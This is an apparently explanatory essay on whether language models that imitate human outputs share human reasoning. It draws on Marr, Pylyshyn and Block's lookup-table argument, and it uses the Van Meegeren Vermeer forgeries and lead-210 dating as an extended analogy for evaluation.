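# Whether models that match human outputs also share human reasoning

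## Imitation training, and what it means to share a way of reasoning

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it largely on human writing, and its output can pass for a person's work, including the explanations it gives for its answers. Researchers in psychology, philosophy and AI disagree about whether its reasoning also resembles a person's.

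A child adding 27 and 15 on paper adds the 7 and the 5, writes down 2, carries 1 and gets 42. A supermarket cash register also gets 42, and the neuroscientist David Marr (1982) pointed out that it may follow the same procedure, since cash registers usually work from the right and carry too. A different machine could look up 42 in a stored table of sums without adding anything. Someone who saw only the answer could not tell which method had produced it.

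### What imitation training rewards

Training usually begins with a very large body of text, which software cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network receives a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. To generate text, the system picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the run and repeats the process (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025, *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*).

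During training the right continuation is already known, because a person wrote it. The loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is for each position

loss = −log p(the token the person wrote).

If the network gave that token a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11. An optimisation procedure adjusts the network's weights, its billions of connection strengths, in small steps to lower the average loss.

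Fine-tuning continues this procedure on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers of assistants use demonstrations, which are good responses to requests written by people, while researchers who want to predict human behaviour use records of choices. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026), in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*, describe the format used for Centaur, a model fine-tuned on transcripts of psychology experiments. In one gambling task, the transcript gives the instructions and then records, trial by trial, which of four options a participant pressed and how many points that press earned. The model is trained to predict the next press.

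This loss does not depend on how the network arrived at its probabilities. Two networks that assign the same probabilities to the same tokens have the same loss, even if one calculates sums and the other looks them up. The network's design rules out some procedures, and a table of memorised answers does not help with text outside the table. But the loss does not favour the human procedure over another that predicts equally well.

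Human text also contains a great deal of written-out reasoning, which the model has to predict too. Floridi and colleagues argue that model output looks reasoned because models pick up the patterns of explanation and argument in this text. They conclude that the models are not really inferring explanations. The training objective doesn't establish that conclusion, because a loss that scores only the output neither guarantees human-like inference nor rules it out. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) are more careful in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. They note that people understand the training objective well because they wrote it, but researchers still have to discover the algorithms that emerged in the network during training.

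Imitation is also only part of how current models are trained. Developers now add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. When the reward depends on a correct final answer, the model is trained to reach that answer rather than to write what a person would have written, so a method no human would use is fully rewarded if it works. Some developers also reward individual steps of written reasoning. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, regard this as a finer check on the written trace but not on the activity behind it. A current model's human-like answer may therefore result partly from either kind of training.

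### Levels of description, and two ways to sort cards

Whether two systems work "the same way" depends on how closely one looks. Marr separated three levels at which one can describe an information-processing device:

- The computational level covers what the device computes and why. A cash register adds because the rules people expect of a bill (buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference) are the rules of addition.
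- The algorithmic level covers how the device represents its inputs and outputs, and the procedure that turns one into the other. For the register this means Arabic numerals and carrying.
- The implementation level covers the physical realisation: wires and transistors in the register, a brain in the child.

Marr called the top level "computational", which misleads many readers because it sounds like a claim about mechanism. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing AI consciousness, calls the corresponding level "behavioural". Ku and colleagues apply Marr's scheme to language models, with next-token prediction at the top, learned representations and procedures in the middle, and weights and artificial neurons at the bottom. A claim of a process match, meaning agreement in the steps and representations that lead to an answer, is mainly about the middle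 level.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn drew a related distinction in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same input-output function. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and run it on the same functional architecture, the set of basic operations built into a system. Weak equivalence can be easy to achieve. Dawson (2022), in *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, gives the example of ELIZA, a 1960s program that conversed so convincingly that it was hard to persuade some people it was not human. It worked by fitting their sentences into templates, and its author never intended it to understand language.

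For example, suppose Anna and Ben each put the same eight cards in order. Anna takes one card at a time and compares it with the cards she has already ordered, starting from the highest, until she finds its place. Ben splits the cards into pairs and orders each pair, merges the pairs into fours by repeatedly taking the lower of the two front cards, then merges the fours the same way. They finish with identical hands whatever cards they are dealt, so their methods are weakly equivalent.

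But their work looks quite different. If the cards arrive already in order, Anna needs 7 comparisons and Ben needs 12. If they arrive in reverse order, Anna needs 28 and Ben still needs 12. Pylyshyn used insertion and merge sorting to make this kind of point. We identify an algorithm mainly by how its number of steps changes with the input, since the total depends on the machine. A match in that pattern is necessary for strong equivalence but not sufficient.

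The architecture clause also requires the same basic operations. A third player, Carla, might insert cards one at a time like Anna but see at a glance where each one belongs. She would follow Anna's method in outline, but finding a card's place would be a single basic operation for her, while Anna needs several comparisons. By Pylyshyn's standard, the two would not be strongly equivalent.

Researchers disagree about whether behaviour can establish so demanding a match. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, a philosophical paper on the evidence for models of the mind, argues that timing data and verbal reports cannot decide between rival computational models unless the states in those models correspond to types of brain state. Pylyshyn answered that an investigator can treat some behaviour as the output to be explained and other behaviour, such as response times, as an index of the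 underlying process. This seems right as a description of how experimental psychology works, although each index needs its own justification.

He attached a warning to it that applies with some force to trained models. A program does not go through the human process just by printing a human-looking response time with its answer, because the response time is only a second output. Models can be trained to imitate timing, hesitation and patterns of exploration too. Rmus and Hardy (2026), in *Process Matters More than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, trained models directly on such measures and found that most of the gain in human likeness disappeared when the task changed.

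### A grade between weak and strong

Richardson and colleagues think Pylyshyn's standard is too strict. They argue that a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) is unlikely to run the same algorithm as a brain and doesn't need to, since different kinds of intelligence are valuable partly because they work differently. They also find weak equivalence too lenient because it ignores process. They therefore propose three grades, keeping "weak", renaming Pylyshyn's standard "hard", and using "strong" for a new middle grade. Two systems meet the strong grade to the extent that both show seven features of activity, however each system realises them.

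| Feature | What it involves | What an observer looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Generative trial and revision | Making many attempts and reworking the failures | Failed attempts that shape the final result |
| Temporal extension | Returning to the same material on separate occasions | Earlier work that changes later work, even without stored notes |
| Engagement with uncertainty | Tolerating not knowing; noticing that a problem is badly posed | Holding back a confident answer that the problem does not support |
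| Feedback with the medium | Letting the proof, canvas or dataset redirect the work | A change of course when the material resists |
| Value-laden framing | Judging which problems and moves are worthwhile | The solver's own framing of the goal |
| Social and dialogical accountability | Answering to other people and their objections | A challenge that changes the framing and the outcome |
| Formative dimension | Becoming a different practitioner through practice | A new approach to the next problem, with past records removed |

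Richardson and colleagues treat these as facets of one cycle, in which a reasoner tries something, meets resistance, reframes the problem, and revises. These features appeal to evaluators because they can be observed in both people and machines without knowing the algorithm of either. For example, an evaluator could give both the same unanswerable question and score whether each one notices that it can't be answered.

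I doubt, however, that a critic would accept this as a test of shared reasoning.

The grade is coarse enough to include honeybee swarms choosing a nest site and slime moulds building transport networks, both of which Richardson and colleagues offer as instances of the cycle. They say they do not claim that all intelligence is human-like. Two systems could therefore match on all seven features and still solve a given problem by unrelated methods. The features would not distinguish Anna from Ben, who differ in the way an evaluator of reasoning wants to detect. The features also fit long projects better than quick judgements. A person who answers an easy question in two seconds is still reasoning in a human way, without drafting or reframing anything.

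Richardson and colleagues are also inconsistent about temporal extension. They list trails and foraging histories as its biological form, and they count the slime that a mould leaves behind as memory stored in its environment. Yet they say a software agent that reads back its own notes only displays the feature, because the solver itself must carry the earlier work forward. It is hard to see why a trail should count if a file does not. Tighter definitions may fix some of this. The audits that would score people and machines on the same tasks are still proposals, and nobody has shown that independent scorers would agree.

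Orr and colleagues take the opposite side and hold models to Pylyshyn's original standard. They imagine a demon that can write down the complete description of any task, including the procedure the agent uses. If the demon described what Centaur does in each of 160 experiments and compared all 12,720 pairs of descriptions, it would find every pair identical. A human participant might gamble in one experiment and remember in another, but Centaur always reads the start of a story about someone in an experiment and predicts how it continues.

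This is a useful reminder that the model and the participant face different tasks, but it establishes less about process than it appears to. "Predict the next token" describes what the network computes. The procedures it has learned for doing so may differ from one story to the next, and one of them might even resemble what the participant did. Ruling that out requires evidence about these procedures, the middle level that the demon's description omits.

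### Why evaluators care about the route

Evaluators can test a model on only a small part of the inputs it will receive in use. Knowing how it produces its outputs helps them predict what it will do on the rest. If they know that Anna sorts by insertion, they can say in advance which deals will slow her down, including deals they have never seen. They could not predict this nearly as well from knowing only that her finished hands have been correct so far.

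In *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998), Pylyshyn gives an example of how a regularity can badly mislead. Observers find a box that emits electrical pulses, and notice that one pattern always comes before another except after a certain third pattern. They could easily write a program that reproduces this. But the box is sending English words in Morse code, and the regularity comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". When the box switches to German, the regularity disappears and the program's predictions fail, even though the box's wiring hasn't changed.

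Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, now an old model, counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the answer was 30 but 17% when it was 29. They suggest the likely reason is that the number 30 is more common in text. A person counting to 30 passes 29 on the way, so their success with 30 letters would be good evidence that they could count 29, but GPT-4's success was not.

*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) discusses an experiment in which people and the model Qwen2.5 rated how natural sentences sound. With no picture present, the model's ratings tracked human ratings closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84 (1 would mean the same ordering). When a picture came before the sentence, the model's ratings bunched towards the middle of the scale, while people's mostly did not. This difference was not apparent from the ratings without pictures. The experimenters suggest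 that people filter the picture out while the model keeps it as part of the context.

How much an evaluator can predict from a shared process depends on the level at which it is shared. Two card players who both sort their hands by insertion will struggle with the same deals, but one may take twice as long over each card. Two solvers who match on Richardson and colleagues' seven features should both revise their answers after a setback, but an evaluator can't predict from the match what either new answer will be.

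## How forged Vermeers were accepted and then exposed

Art historians face a version of the evaluator's problem when they try to work out from a finished painting who made it, when and how. Han van Meegeren (1889–1947), a Dutch painter, sold his own pictures as newly discovered works by Johannes Vermeer, who lived in Delft in the seventeenth century. The pictures passed one set of tests and failed another, so we can compare the tests.

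Van Meegeren's most successful forgery was *The Supper at Emmaus*, which shows Christ breaking bread in the company of two disciples and a maid. He painted it in 1936 and 1937. The Boijmans Museum in Rotterdam bought it in 1938 for 520,000 guilders, a very high price at the time.

### Paint that behaved as if it were old

Oil paint takes decades to harden fully and stop dissolving in solvents, and examiners used this to check a picture's age. *Han van Meegeren*, the Winterthur museum's account of the case, describes how an examiner dabbed a little alcohol on the surface with a swab and tried to push in a heated needle. If colour came off on the swab, or the needle went in easily, the paint was recent. Examiners could also analyse the pigments and take X-rays, which might show another picture underneath.

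Van Meegeren knew these methods and prepared for them. He scraped most of the picture off an old canvas, as Richardson (1950) recounts in *The Van Meegeren affair*. For blue he used ultramarine made from lapis lazuli, an expensive pigment that painters used in Vermeer's time. He bought it in bulk from the paint-maker Winsor & Newton, according to a Scotland Yard report that Bailey (2010) describes in *The source of infamous forger Van Meegeren's secret supplies exposed*. He also mixed a phenol-formaldehyde resin into his paint and baked the finished picture at a little over 100 °C, which turned the resin into Bakelite, an early plastic. Finally he rolled the canvas round a cylinder in several directions to crack the paint, and filled the cracks with ink to imitate old dirt.

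The Bakelite made Van Meegeren's new paint hard and insoluble when he baked it in an oven, so the swab and needle tests gave the same results as they would for an old picture. Examiners used these tests to judge the paint's age, but the tests measured only its hardness and solubility.

### How the Emmaus won acceptance

Blankert shows in *The Case of Han van Meegeren's Fake Vermeer Supper at Emmaus Reconsidered* that letters that came to light in 1996 contradict the popular story, in which the scholar Abraham Bredius recognised the picture as a Vermeer at once and persuaded the art world. Bredius told this story himself in November 1937, when he announced the picture as Vermeer's masterpiece in the *Burlington Magazine*.

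Van Meegeren's go-between, a lawyer named Gerard Boon, took the painting to Bredius in Monaco in the summer of 1937, along with an invented pedigree. In Richardson's version, the pedigree involved a Dutch castle and a family that had moved to the south of France with its pictures. Bredius, who was 82, distrusted both the painting and the pedigree. He asked for further research and refused to keep the picture in his house. By early September he had changed his mind, for reasons that remain unknown.

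On 4 October 1937 two representatives of the art dealer Joseph Duveen, Edward Fowles and Armand Lowengard, examined the painting in a Paris bank vault. They cabled New York that it was a "rotten fake". Boon told Bredius this, but suggested that the dealers might be disparaging the picture to buy it cheaply. By then Bredius had committed himself and could hardly back down without losing face.

Fowles and Lowengard, judging by eye, got the right answer eight years before any confession. It is less clear how much this was due to their skill at judging by eye. In the 1920s Duveen's firm had bought and sold several "newly discovered Vermeers" that scholars now regard as fakes, and Bredius was the first to doubt one of them in public. Fowles also had a reason to be suspicious before he looked. In 1932 Bredius had published another new Vermeer, which dealers privately called an obvious fake, and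 Blankert thinks Fowles and Lowengard remembered this in the vault.

Richardson wrote in 1950 that Bredius's reputation was unimpeachable and that this helps explain why no expert objected in print, but Blankert says specialists had stopped taking Bredius's discoveries seriously. The dealers' correspondence supports Blankert, which makes it harder to explain why respected scholars accepted the *Emmaus*. They may have accepted it partly because it matched what they hoped to find. Richardson explains that Vermeer scholars in the 1930s believed the artist had painted a series of religious pictures for a secret society, and that he had been to Italy and absorbed Caravaggio's influence. The *Emmaus* fitted both theories, but this should have counted for little as evidence that it was genuine, because a forger could have read the theories too.

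Blankert attributes the forgery's success mostly to an unplanned combination of a crafty forger, an unsteady old scholar and an over-enthusiastic museum director. Keazor (2014), in *Das System Han van Meegerens*, raises the alternative that the forger had worked out a system. Objections had no effect once the museum had put the picture on show. The Hague painter Louis Meijs called it a fake at a meeting of his artists' society in September 1938, and a few colleagues supported him at first.

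### Forgeries as standards of comparison

Scholars judge a doubtful Vermeer by comparing it with accepted ones. Even the detailed method of Giovanni Morelli, the nineteenth-century critic who compared how painters drew ears and hands, depends on accepted works. Fewer than forty Vermeers survive, so one wrongly accepted painting can badly distort the comparison.

Two 1939 monographs on Vermeer, by Eduard Plietzsch and Arie de Vries, included the *Emmaus* and praised it. From then on, biblical scenes with large-headed, heavy-lidded figures were a documented type of Vermeer. Van Meegeren then painted more of them, including a *Last Supper*, a *Washing of the Feet* and the *Christ and the Adulteress* that Hermann Göring acquired. These resembled the *Emmaus* far more than Vermeer's quiet interiors, so a buyer who compared them with the *Emmaus* was comparing one Van Meegeren with another. The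 philosopher Nelson Goodman discussed this effect alongside his argument about perfect forgeries.

According to *Art Experts Hoaxed*, a newspaper report from October 1947, Van Meegeren had claimed that the *Emmaus* came from an old Italian collection, and for that reason he thought he had to forge another Dutch master, Pieter de Hooch. This conflicts with Richardson's account of the painting's provenance, so at least one of the two is unreliable on the details.

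Richardson thought the later fakes were "blatant horrors", so he found their acceptance harder to understand than that of the *Emmaus*. Comparing them with a set of pictures that already included fakes would explain some of it, but this is an inference from the order of events. The war is another possible explanation. The Boijmans Museum put the *Emmaus* in an air-raid shelter in August 1939 and kept it there until after the confession. Other museums had also stored their pictures. Scholars could hardly travel and had to judge largely from reproductions, which show composition but hide most of the evidence in the paint.

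The Rijksmuseum paid 1.3 million guilders for *The Washing of the Feet*, but the curator Willy Auping disparaged the picture in his diary, according to CODART, a network of curators of Dutch and Flemish art.

Scholars excluded some false Vermeers. Plietzsch and De Vries both ignored Bredius's 1932 discovery and a *Mary Magdalen Under the Cross* that the director of the Boijmans Museum had attributed to Vermeer in 1935. But such screening works best on poor imitations. The forgery that got through was the most convincing, and so the most likely to mislead people who later relied on it. A collection of "human" answers that includes text written by a model has the same weakness.

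### The confession and the Coremans committee

After the liberation, Dutch investigators traced the sale of Göring's Vermeer to Van Meegeren and arrested him on 29 May 1945 for collaborating with the enemy. Six weeks later he said that he had painted the picture himself, along with the *Emmaus*, several other Vermeers and two De Hoochs. Many people thought he was lying to escape a charge of treason.

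To convince investigators that he was the forger, Van Meegeren began another fake Vermeer in custody, *Jesus among the Doctors*. When he learned that the charge had changed to forgery, he refused to finish and age it, hoping to keep his ageing method secret. The picture showed that he could paint in roughly the right style, but it was much weaker than the *Emmaus*, so sceptics doubted that the same man had painted both.

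The court appointed an international committee under the Belgian chemist Paul Coremans, who carried out the technical analysis with Wiebo Froentjes and Martin de Wild. They found phenol-formaldehyde resin in the paint. Chemists discovered this resin only around the end of the nineteenth century, so Vermeer could not have used it. They also found traces of cobalt blue, a nineteenth-century pigment, in the ultramarine in some of the pictures. Accounts of the case usually attribute this to the forger's carelessness, but he may not have known about the cobalt if it was already in the paint he bought.

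*Forgeries of Vermeer paintings*, from the Netherlands Institute for Art History (RKD), explains what the committee saw in the X-rays. In a genuine old master, the cracks on the surface correspond with those in the X-radiograph, but the suspected pictures had many more cracks on the surface. In *Chemistry World*, Toh describes a mismatch between the painted layer, which Van Meegeren had cracked artificially, and the older priming layer beneath it. The X-rays also revealed remains of the earlier paint he had scraped away. Honest painters reused canvases too, so this proved little alone, but it supported his account of his method.

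The committee also compared X-radiographs of faces. Lead white blocks X-rays, so these images show where a painter applied it and how thickly. The contrast between light and dark areas is strong in the face of Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring* but weak in faces of similar size in the suspected pictures, such as that of St John in the *Last Supper*. Van Meegeren's faces looked properly lit when viewed from the front, but he had distributed the lead white differently from Vermeer. This is the committee's most direct evidence of how he worked, but it is weaker proof of forgery than the resin because it depends on how much the contrast varies among genuine Vermeers.

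The resin later helped identify another of his pictures. The Courtauld in London owns a copy of the Dutch painter Dirck van Baburen's *The Procuress*, which its donor had believed to be a Van Meegeren. An analysis in 2009 found no modern pigments, but further work found Bakelite. Winterthur treats the attribution as confirmed because Van Meegeren is the only forger known to have used the resin. The argument is reasonable, but it would fail if another forger had used Bakelite without getting caught.

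Van Meegeren's trial opened in October 1947. He received a one-year sentence for forgery and died that December. Some defenders still insisted that the *Emmaus* was genuine. D.G. van Beuningen, the collector who owned the *Last Supper*, sued Coremans. The Belgian critic Jean Decoen published a book in 1951 arguing that both paintings were genuine, and he was still recruiting scientists to support his claim in the 1970s.

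The defenders' main argument was about quality. The committee answered that Van Meegeren was fiercely determined to prove himself when he painted the *Emmaus*, and took less trouble once he saw how easily it sold. This fits his statement to the court, quoted by Essential Vermeer, that he wanted to show his worth as a painter. The committee's explanation may well be true, but nobody could test it.

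### Dating lead by its radioactivity

Radiochemistry provided a test that did not depend on anyone's view of the picture's quality. For centuries painters' standard white was lead white, a pigment made from lead metal. The metal comes from ore, and nearly all ore contains a little uranium. Uranium decays through a long series of radioactive elements, including radium-226, with a half-life of about 1,600 years, and further down the series, lead-210, with a half-life of 22 years.

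In undisturbed ore, decaying radium replaces the lead-210 as fast as it disappears. The two then have equal activity, meaning the same number of atoms of each disintegrate per minute. Smelting upsets this balance because lead-210 behaves chemically like any other lead and stays with the metal, while most of the radium goes into the waste. With most of its supply gone, the lead-210 declines until its activity matches that of the remaining radium. In *The Mysterious Box* (1970), Keisch compares the decay series to lakes joined by waterfalls. If someone closes most of one waterfall, the small lake below it drains until its outflow equals the remaining trickle.

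Keisch, Feller and colleagues (1967) turned this into a way of distinguishing old paint from modern paint. Suppose P is the activity of the lead-210 and R is the activity of the radium. New lead-210 forms at a rate set by R, and existing lead-210 decays at a rate set by P, so P changes in proportion to the gap between them:

dP/dt = −λ(P − R), where λ = ln 2 / 22, or about 0.0315 per year.

Radium decays so slowly that R is nearly constant over the life of a painting. Solving the equation gives the formula that Keisch and colleagues used:

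[Pb]ₜ − [Ra] = ([Pb]₀ − [Ra]) e^(−λt)

Here [Pb]ₜ is the lead-210 activity today, [Pb]₀ is the lead-210 activity when the smelter separated the lead from its ore, t is the number of years since then, and [Ra] is the radium activity. The gap between the lead-210 and radium activities halves every 22 years.

Chemists measure lead-210 through its product polonium-210, whose activity equals that of lead-210 after a few years. They dissolve the paint, let the polonium deposit on a silver disc and count its alpha particles. Then they extract the radium from the remaining solution and count it separately. Researchers had tried the idea about 25 years earlier, but they could only count all the alpha particles together, which proved useless. The newer detectors were sensitive enough for tiny samples, and Keisch describes taking 20 milligrams of lead white from the edge of a picture. At an activity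 of 2 disintegrations per minute per gram of lead, a sample that small produces about one every half hour, so the counting takes days.

The formula would give the painting's age if anyone knew [Pb]₀, but nobody can measure it afterwards, and it varies too much to guess. Lead-210 activity in the ores that Keisch and colleagues tested ranged from almost zero to 170 disintegrations per minute per gram of lead. Smelters also removed very different shares of the radium. In the processed samples, the initial lead-210 activity ranged from about 6 to more than 1,000 times the remaining radium activity. Keisch and colleagues therefore used the formula to test a claimed age instead of calculating an exact one. They assumed that the claimed date was right and worked out what [Pb]₀ would have been.

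### Two hypothetical paintings

They illustrated this with two imaginary pictures, each supposedly from the seventeenth century but possibly forged in 1922, about two half-lives before the analysis.

Painting A has a polonium-210 activity of 2.0 and a radium-226 activity of 0.1, both in disintegrations per minute per gram of lead. The gap is 1.9. If the painting is 350 years old, the gap has halved almost 16 times, so when the paint was new it was

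1.9 × 2^(350/22) ≈ 117,000.

Keisch and colleagues worked out starting values for about 68 samples, and the highest were between 100 and 200. The lead in Painting A would have had to start out hundreds of times more radioactive than any of these. If the painting dates from 1922, the gap has halved only twice and the starting activity was 1.9 × 4 + 0.1, or 7.7, which is quite ordinary.

Measurement error cannot reconcile the readings with the earlier date. The uncertainties are 0.2 for the polonium and 0.1 for the radium. If a 350-year-old painting had started at no more than 200, the polonium and radium values would now differ by only about 0.003.

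Painting B has a lead-210 activity of 1.5 and a radium activity of 1.4, each with an uncertainty of 0.2. The gap of 0.1 is smaller than the error, so multiplying it by 60,000 would give a meaningless result. Keisch and colleagues instead considered how much radium the smelter must have left in the lead. If painting B dates from 1922, its lead-210 activity started at about 1.8, only 1.3 times its radium activity. The typical ratio in their samples was about 80. They put the odds against a date after 1900 at better than 100 to 1.

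The odds were only about 3 to 1 that painting B dates from the early nineteenth century or before. The test can rule out a twentieth-century forgery, but it doesn't show that the painting is a Vermeer, because a copy made in 1820 could have given the same measurements.

Impurities can distort the result in either direction. Painters sometimes mixed lead white with gypsum, and when Keisch and colleagues added 10% gypsum to a sample, the measured radium fell to about a quarter of its true value. This could make an old painting look modern. Some natural mineral pigments contain enough radium and lead-210 to hide the difference between the two in modern paint, which makes a forgery look old. Keisch and colleagues advised sampling nearly pure lead white.

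### The Emmaus measured

Keisch (1968) then improved and applied the method in *Dating works of art through their natural radioactivity*. *Art Forgery*, a mathematics exercise based on the case, credits Keisch with settling in 1968 whether the *Emmaus* was a forgery. *The Van Meegeren Art Forgeries*, another teaching text, gives measurements for the *Emmaus* and five other suspected forgeries. The last column below shows the formula's result for each set of measurements, assuming the painting was 300 years old.

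| Painting | Polonium-210 | Radium-226 | Implied lead-210 when new |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Supper at Emmaus* | 8.5 | 0.8 | 98,000 |
| *Washing of the Feet* | 12.6 | 0.26 | 157,000 |
| *Woman Reading Music* | 10.3 | 0.3 | 127,000 |
| *Woman Playing Mandolin* | 8.2 | 0.17 | 102,000 |
| *Lace Maker* | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1,300 (gap too small to use) |
| *Laughing Girl* | 5.5 | 6.0 | below zero (gap too small to use) |

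The *Emmaus* fails as clearly as painting A. *The Van Meegeren Art Forgeries* treats only starting activities above 30,000 as absurd, to allow for a few very rich uranium ores. If the *Emmaus* were a genuine Vermeer, its starting activity would have been more than three times that limit. If Van Meegeren painted it about 31 years before the measurement, the starting activity was about 21, well within the normal range.

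This shows that the lead was modern but does not identify the painter, and Keisch wrote only that Van Meegeren was probably telling the truth. The evidence that Van Meegeren was the painter is his confession, the resin and the remains of the old picture under the paint.

The paintings in the last two rows appear to be the *Lacemaker* and *Smiling Girl* that Duveen's firm sold in the 1920s. The National Gallery of Art in Washington, which sponsored Keisch's research, displayed them as Vermeers until the mid-1970s. Blankert says that both now count as certifiable fakes, and finds it plausible that they are by Theodorus van Wijngaarden, a friend of Van Meegeren. If the rows do refer to these two fakes, the method that exposed the *Emmaus* gave two other forgeries of the same period the result expected for old paint. The forger may have used old lead white, or a radioactive mineral pigment may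 have contaminated the samples. Either way, a modern result is strong evidence against a seventeenth-century date, but an old result is much weaker evidence that Vermeer made the painting.

### What the forger had not controlled

Van Meegeren worked on the properties he expected examiners to check. The tests that exposed him measured uncontrolled by-products of his methods. To make the paint as hard as old paint, he used a resin that a chemist could identify. Rolling the canvas produced convincing cracks on the surface but no matching ones underneath. His lead white was the right pigment, but he could not give it the radioactivity of lead smelted three centuries earlier.

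A test's success depended more on whether the forger knew about it and could prepare for it than on whether it was done in a laboratory or by eye. The alcohol swab was a laboratory test of a sort and it failed, while Fowles and Lowengard judged the picture correctly by looking at it. The case is still often told as a victory of the laboratory over the eye.

Lead-210 shows when the lead was separated from its ore, so a painting made with modern lead white would fail the test even if the painter had followed Vermeer's procedure stroke for stroke. The weak contrast in the X-rayed faces is less conclusive about the date but reveals more about the painting process. Similarly, proving that an answer came from a neural network does not prove that the steps behind it differed from a person's.

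Keisch and colleagues warned that forgeries tend to improve as forgers learn about new methods of examination and find ways round them. Their own measurements suggest that a forger might get round this method by making lead white from old lead. Lead from a sixteenth-century English pipe and a piece of Roman lead both had almost no activity from either polonium or radium, so lead white made from such metal would show no detectable gap between the two.

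A forger had no reason to take this trouble in 1937, but would have had one after reading the 1967 paper. A test result that dates a painting as old is therefore weaker evidence if the painting first appeared after the method became public. Evaluators likewise have to ask whether a model appeared after a measure of human-like behaviour was published, because developers can train on the measure, as Rmus and Hardy did with theirs.

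## Whether matching outputs is evidence of matching reasoning

When a model's answers agree with people's, it is tempting to conclude that the model reached them in the same way. Set out in steps, the inference is:

1. The model matches people over the tested range of tasks.
2. A shared process is the best explanation of the match.
3. So the model probably shares the human process.

Inferring matching reasoning from matching outputs is what philosophers call abduction, or reasoning from an observation to its best explanation. They have argued about it for decades in connection with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) recounts a dispute from the 1970s in which James Moor treated a pass as evidence that the machine thinks. Stalker replied that a better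 explanation was that the machine was following a particular computational procedure. Moor thought his own explanation was at least as good. Shieber points out that such explanations are hard to rank without assuming the answer, and that the best one available may still be wrong.

Evaluators can use ordinary statistics to support the claim that the model matches people. Shieber compares this to estimating the size of a red region on a black board by throwing darts at random and measuring the share that land in the red. If a system has a "general capacity" when it answers at least half of all possible questions correctly, then the probability that a system without that capacity answers more than three-quarters of k randomly chosen questions correctly is less than e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and less than 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

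Matching outputs on a sample of questions support a general claim that a model's outputs match people's only if the evaluator draws the questions at random from the whole range the claim covers. Testing a thousand sentences without pictures would not have revealed how differently Qwen2.5 and people rate sentences that follow a picture. Even a perfect sample supports only the claim that the outputs match, so the further claim that shared reasoning best explains the match needs a separate defence.

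### Block's table of conversations

The philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes an imaginary machine that would match people without any reasoning of its own. Programmers list every string of sentences that two parties could type in an hour. The list is finite because people can type only so much in that time. The programmers keep the strings in which one party's replies are all sensible, perhaps because they are what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said.

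When the judge types sentence A, the machine then only has to find the stored strings that begin with A, pick one at random and print its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, it finds the strings that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. This continues until the hour is up. The machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge might type, so no conversation within the hour would expose it.

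Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a stored list of sensible conversations, and concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they are not evidence of his own ability.

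Block's conclusion was about intelligence in general, which he did not think requires a human process. In the same paper, he imagines Martians who behave just as we do, trade with us and contribute to our journals, but whose minds turn out to work differently. For example, one kind of mind might draw inferences directly from English sentences, while another might first translate them into a logical language, which takes extra work but allows simpler rules of inference. Block says it would be chauvinism to deny that the Martians are intelligent.

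The Martians are a more serious problem than the table for an evaluator who wants to know whether a model reasons as people do. Their outputs match people's completely, and their reasoning is as rich as ours but different. Objections that depend on the table being crude or enormous don't rule out this possibility.

### How large the table would have to be

The obvious objection to Block's table is that it would be too large to build. He considers an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. That is a fair defence of his argument, but an evaluator has a real machine and wants to know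 how it probably works.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation a table could cover. At 200 words a minute and about 5 bits of information per word, speech carries roughly 16.7 bits a second. The number of possible conversations therefore doubles about 17 times every second, and a table with N bits of storage runs out after

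t = log₂ N / 16.7 seconds.

Shieber then supposed that the table filled the universe and stored one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across. It would cover about 37 seconds of conversation. Signals also have to cross the machine in time to deliver a reply, which reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. A universe ten times as old would add less than a second to the 37 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a terabit of storage per cubic centimetre would cover less than six seconds.

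A system that converses sensibly for an hour, whatever the judge types, cannot have stored all its replies. It must compute at least some of them from something much shorter than the full list, and in this sense it compresses the list. This rules out a pure lookup table but not partial memorisation. Block suggests a hybrid with a modest store of conversations and some tricks like ELIZA's, which might do as well as ordinary people, who get bored and misread questions.

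Compression also doesn't have to take the human form. A table of every sum of two six-digit numbers would need 810 billion entries, while column addition needs only the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. But a program that converts both numbers to binary, adds them and converts the result back is also short. Block gives a more extreme example, a computer that predicts your replies by calculating the movements of every particle in your body. It solves the same equations over and over, so a longer conversation does not require a rapidly growing store of replies. Nobody could build this computer, but it shows that a system can match a person without memorising replies or using that person's methods.

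Shieber says his argument defeats Block's objection but doesn't prove that passing the Turing test is sufficient for intelligence. Showing that the machine reasons like a human would require an even stronger argument.

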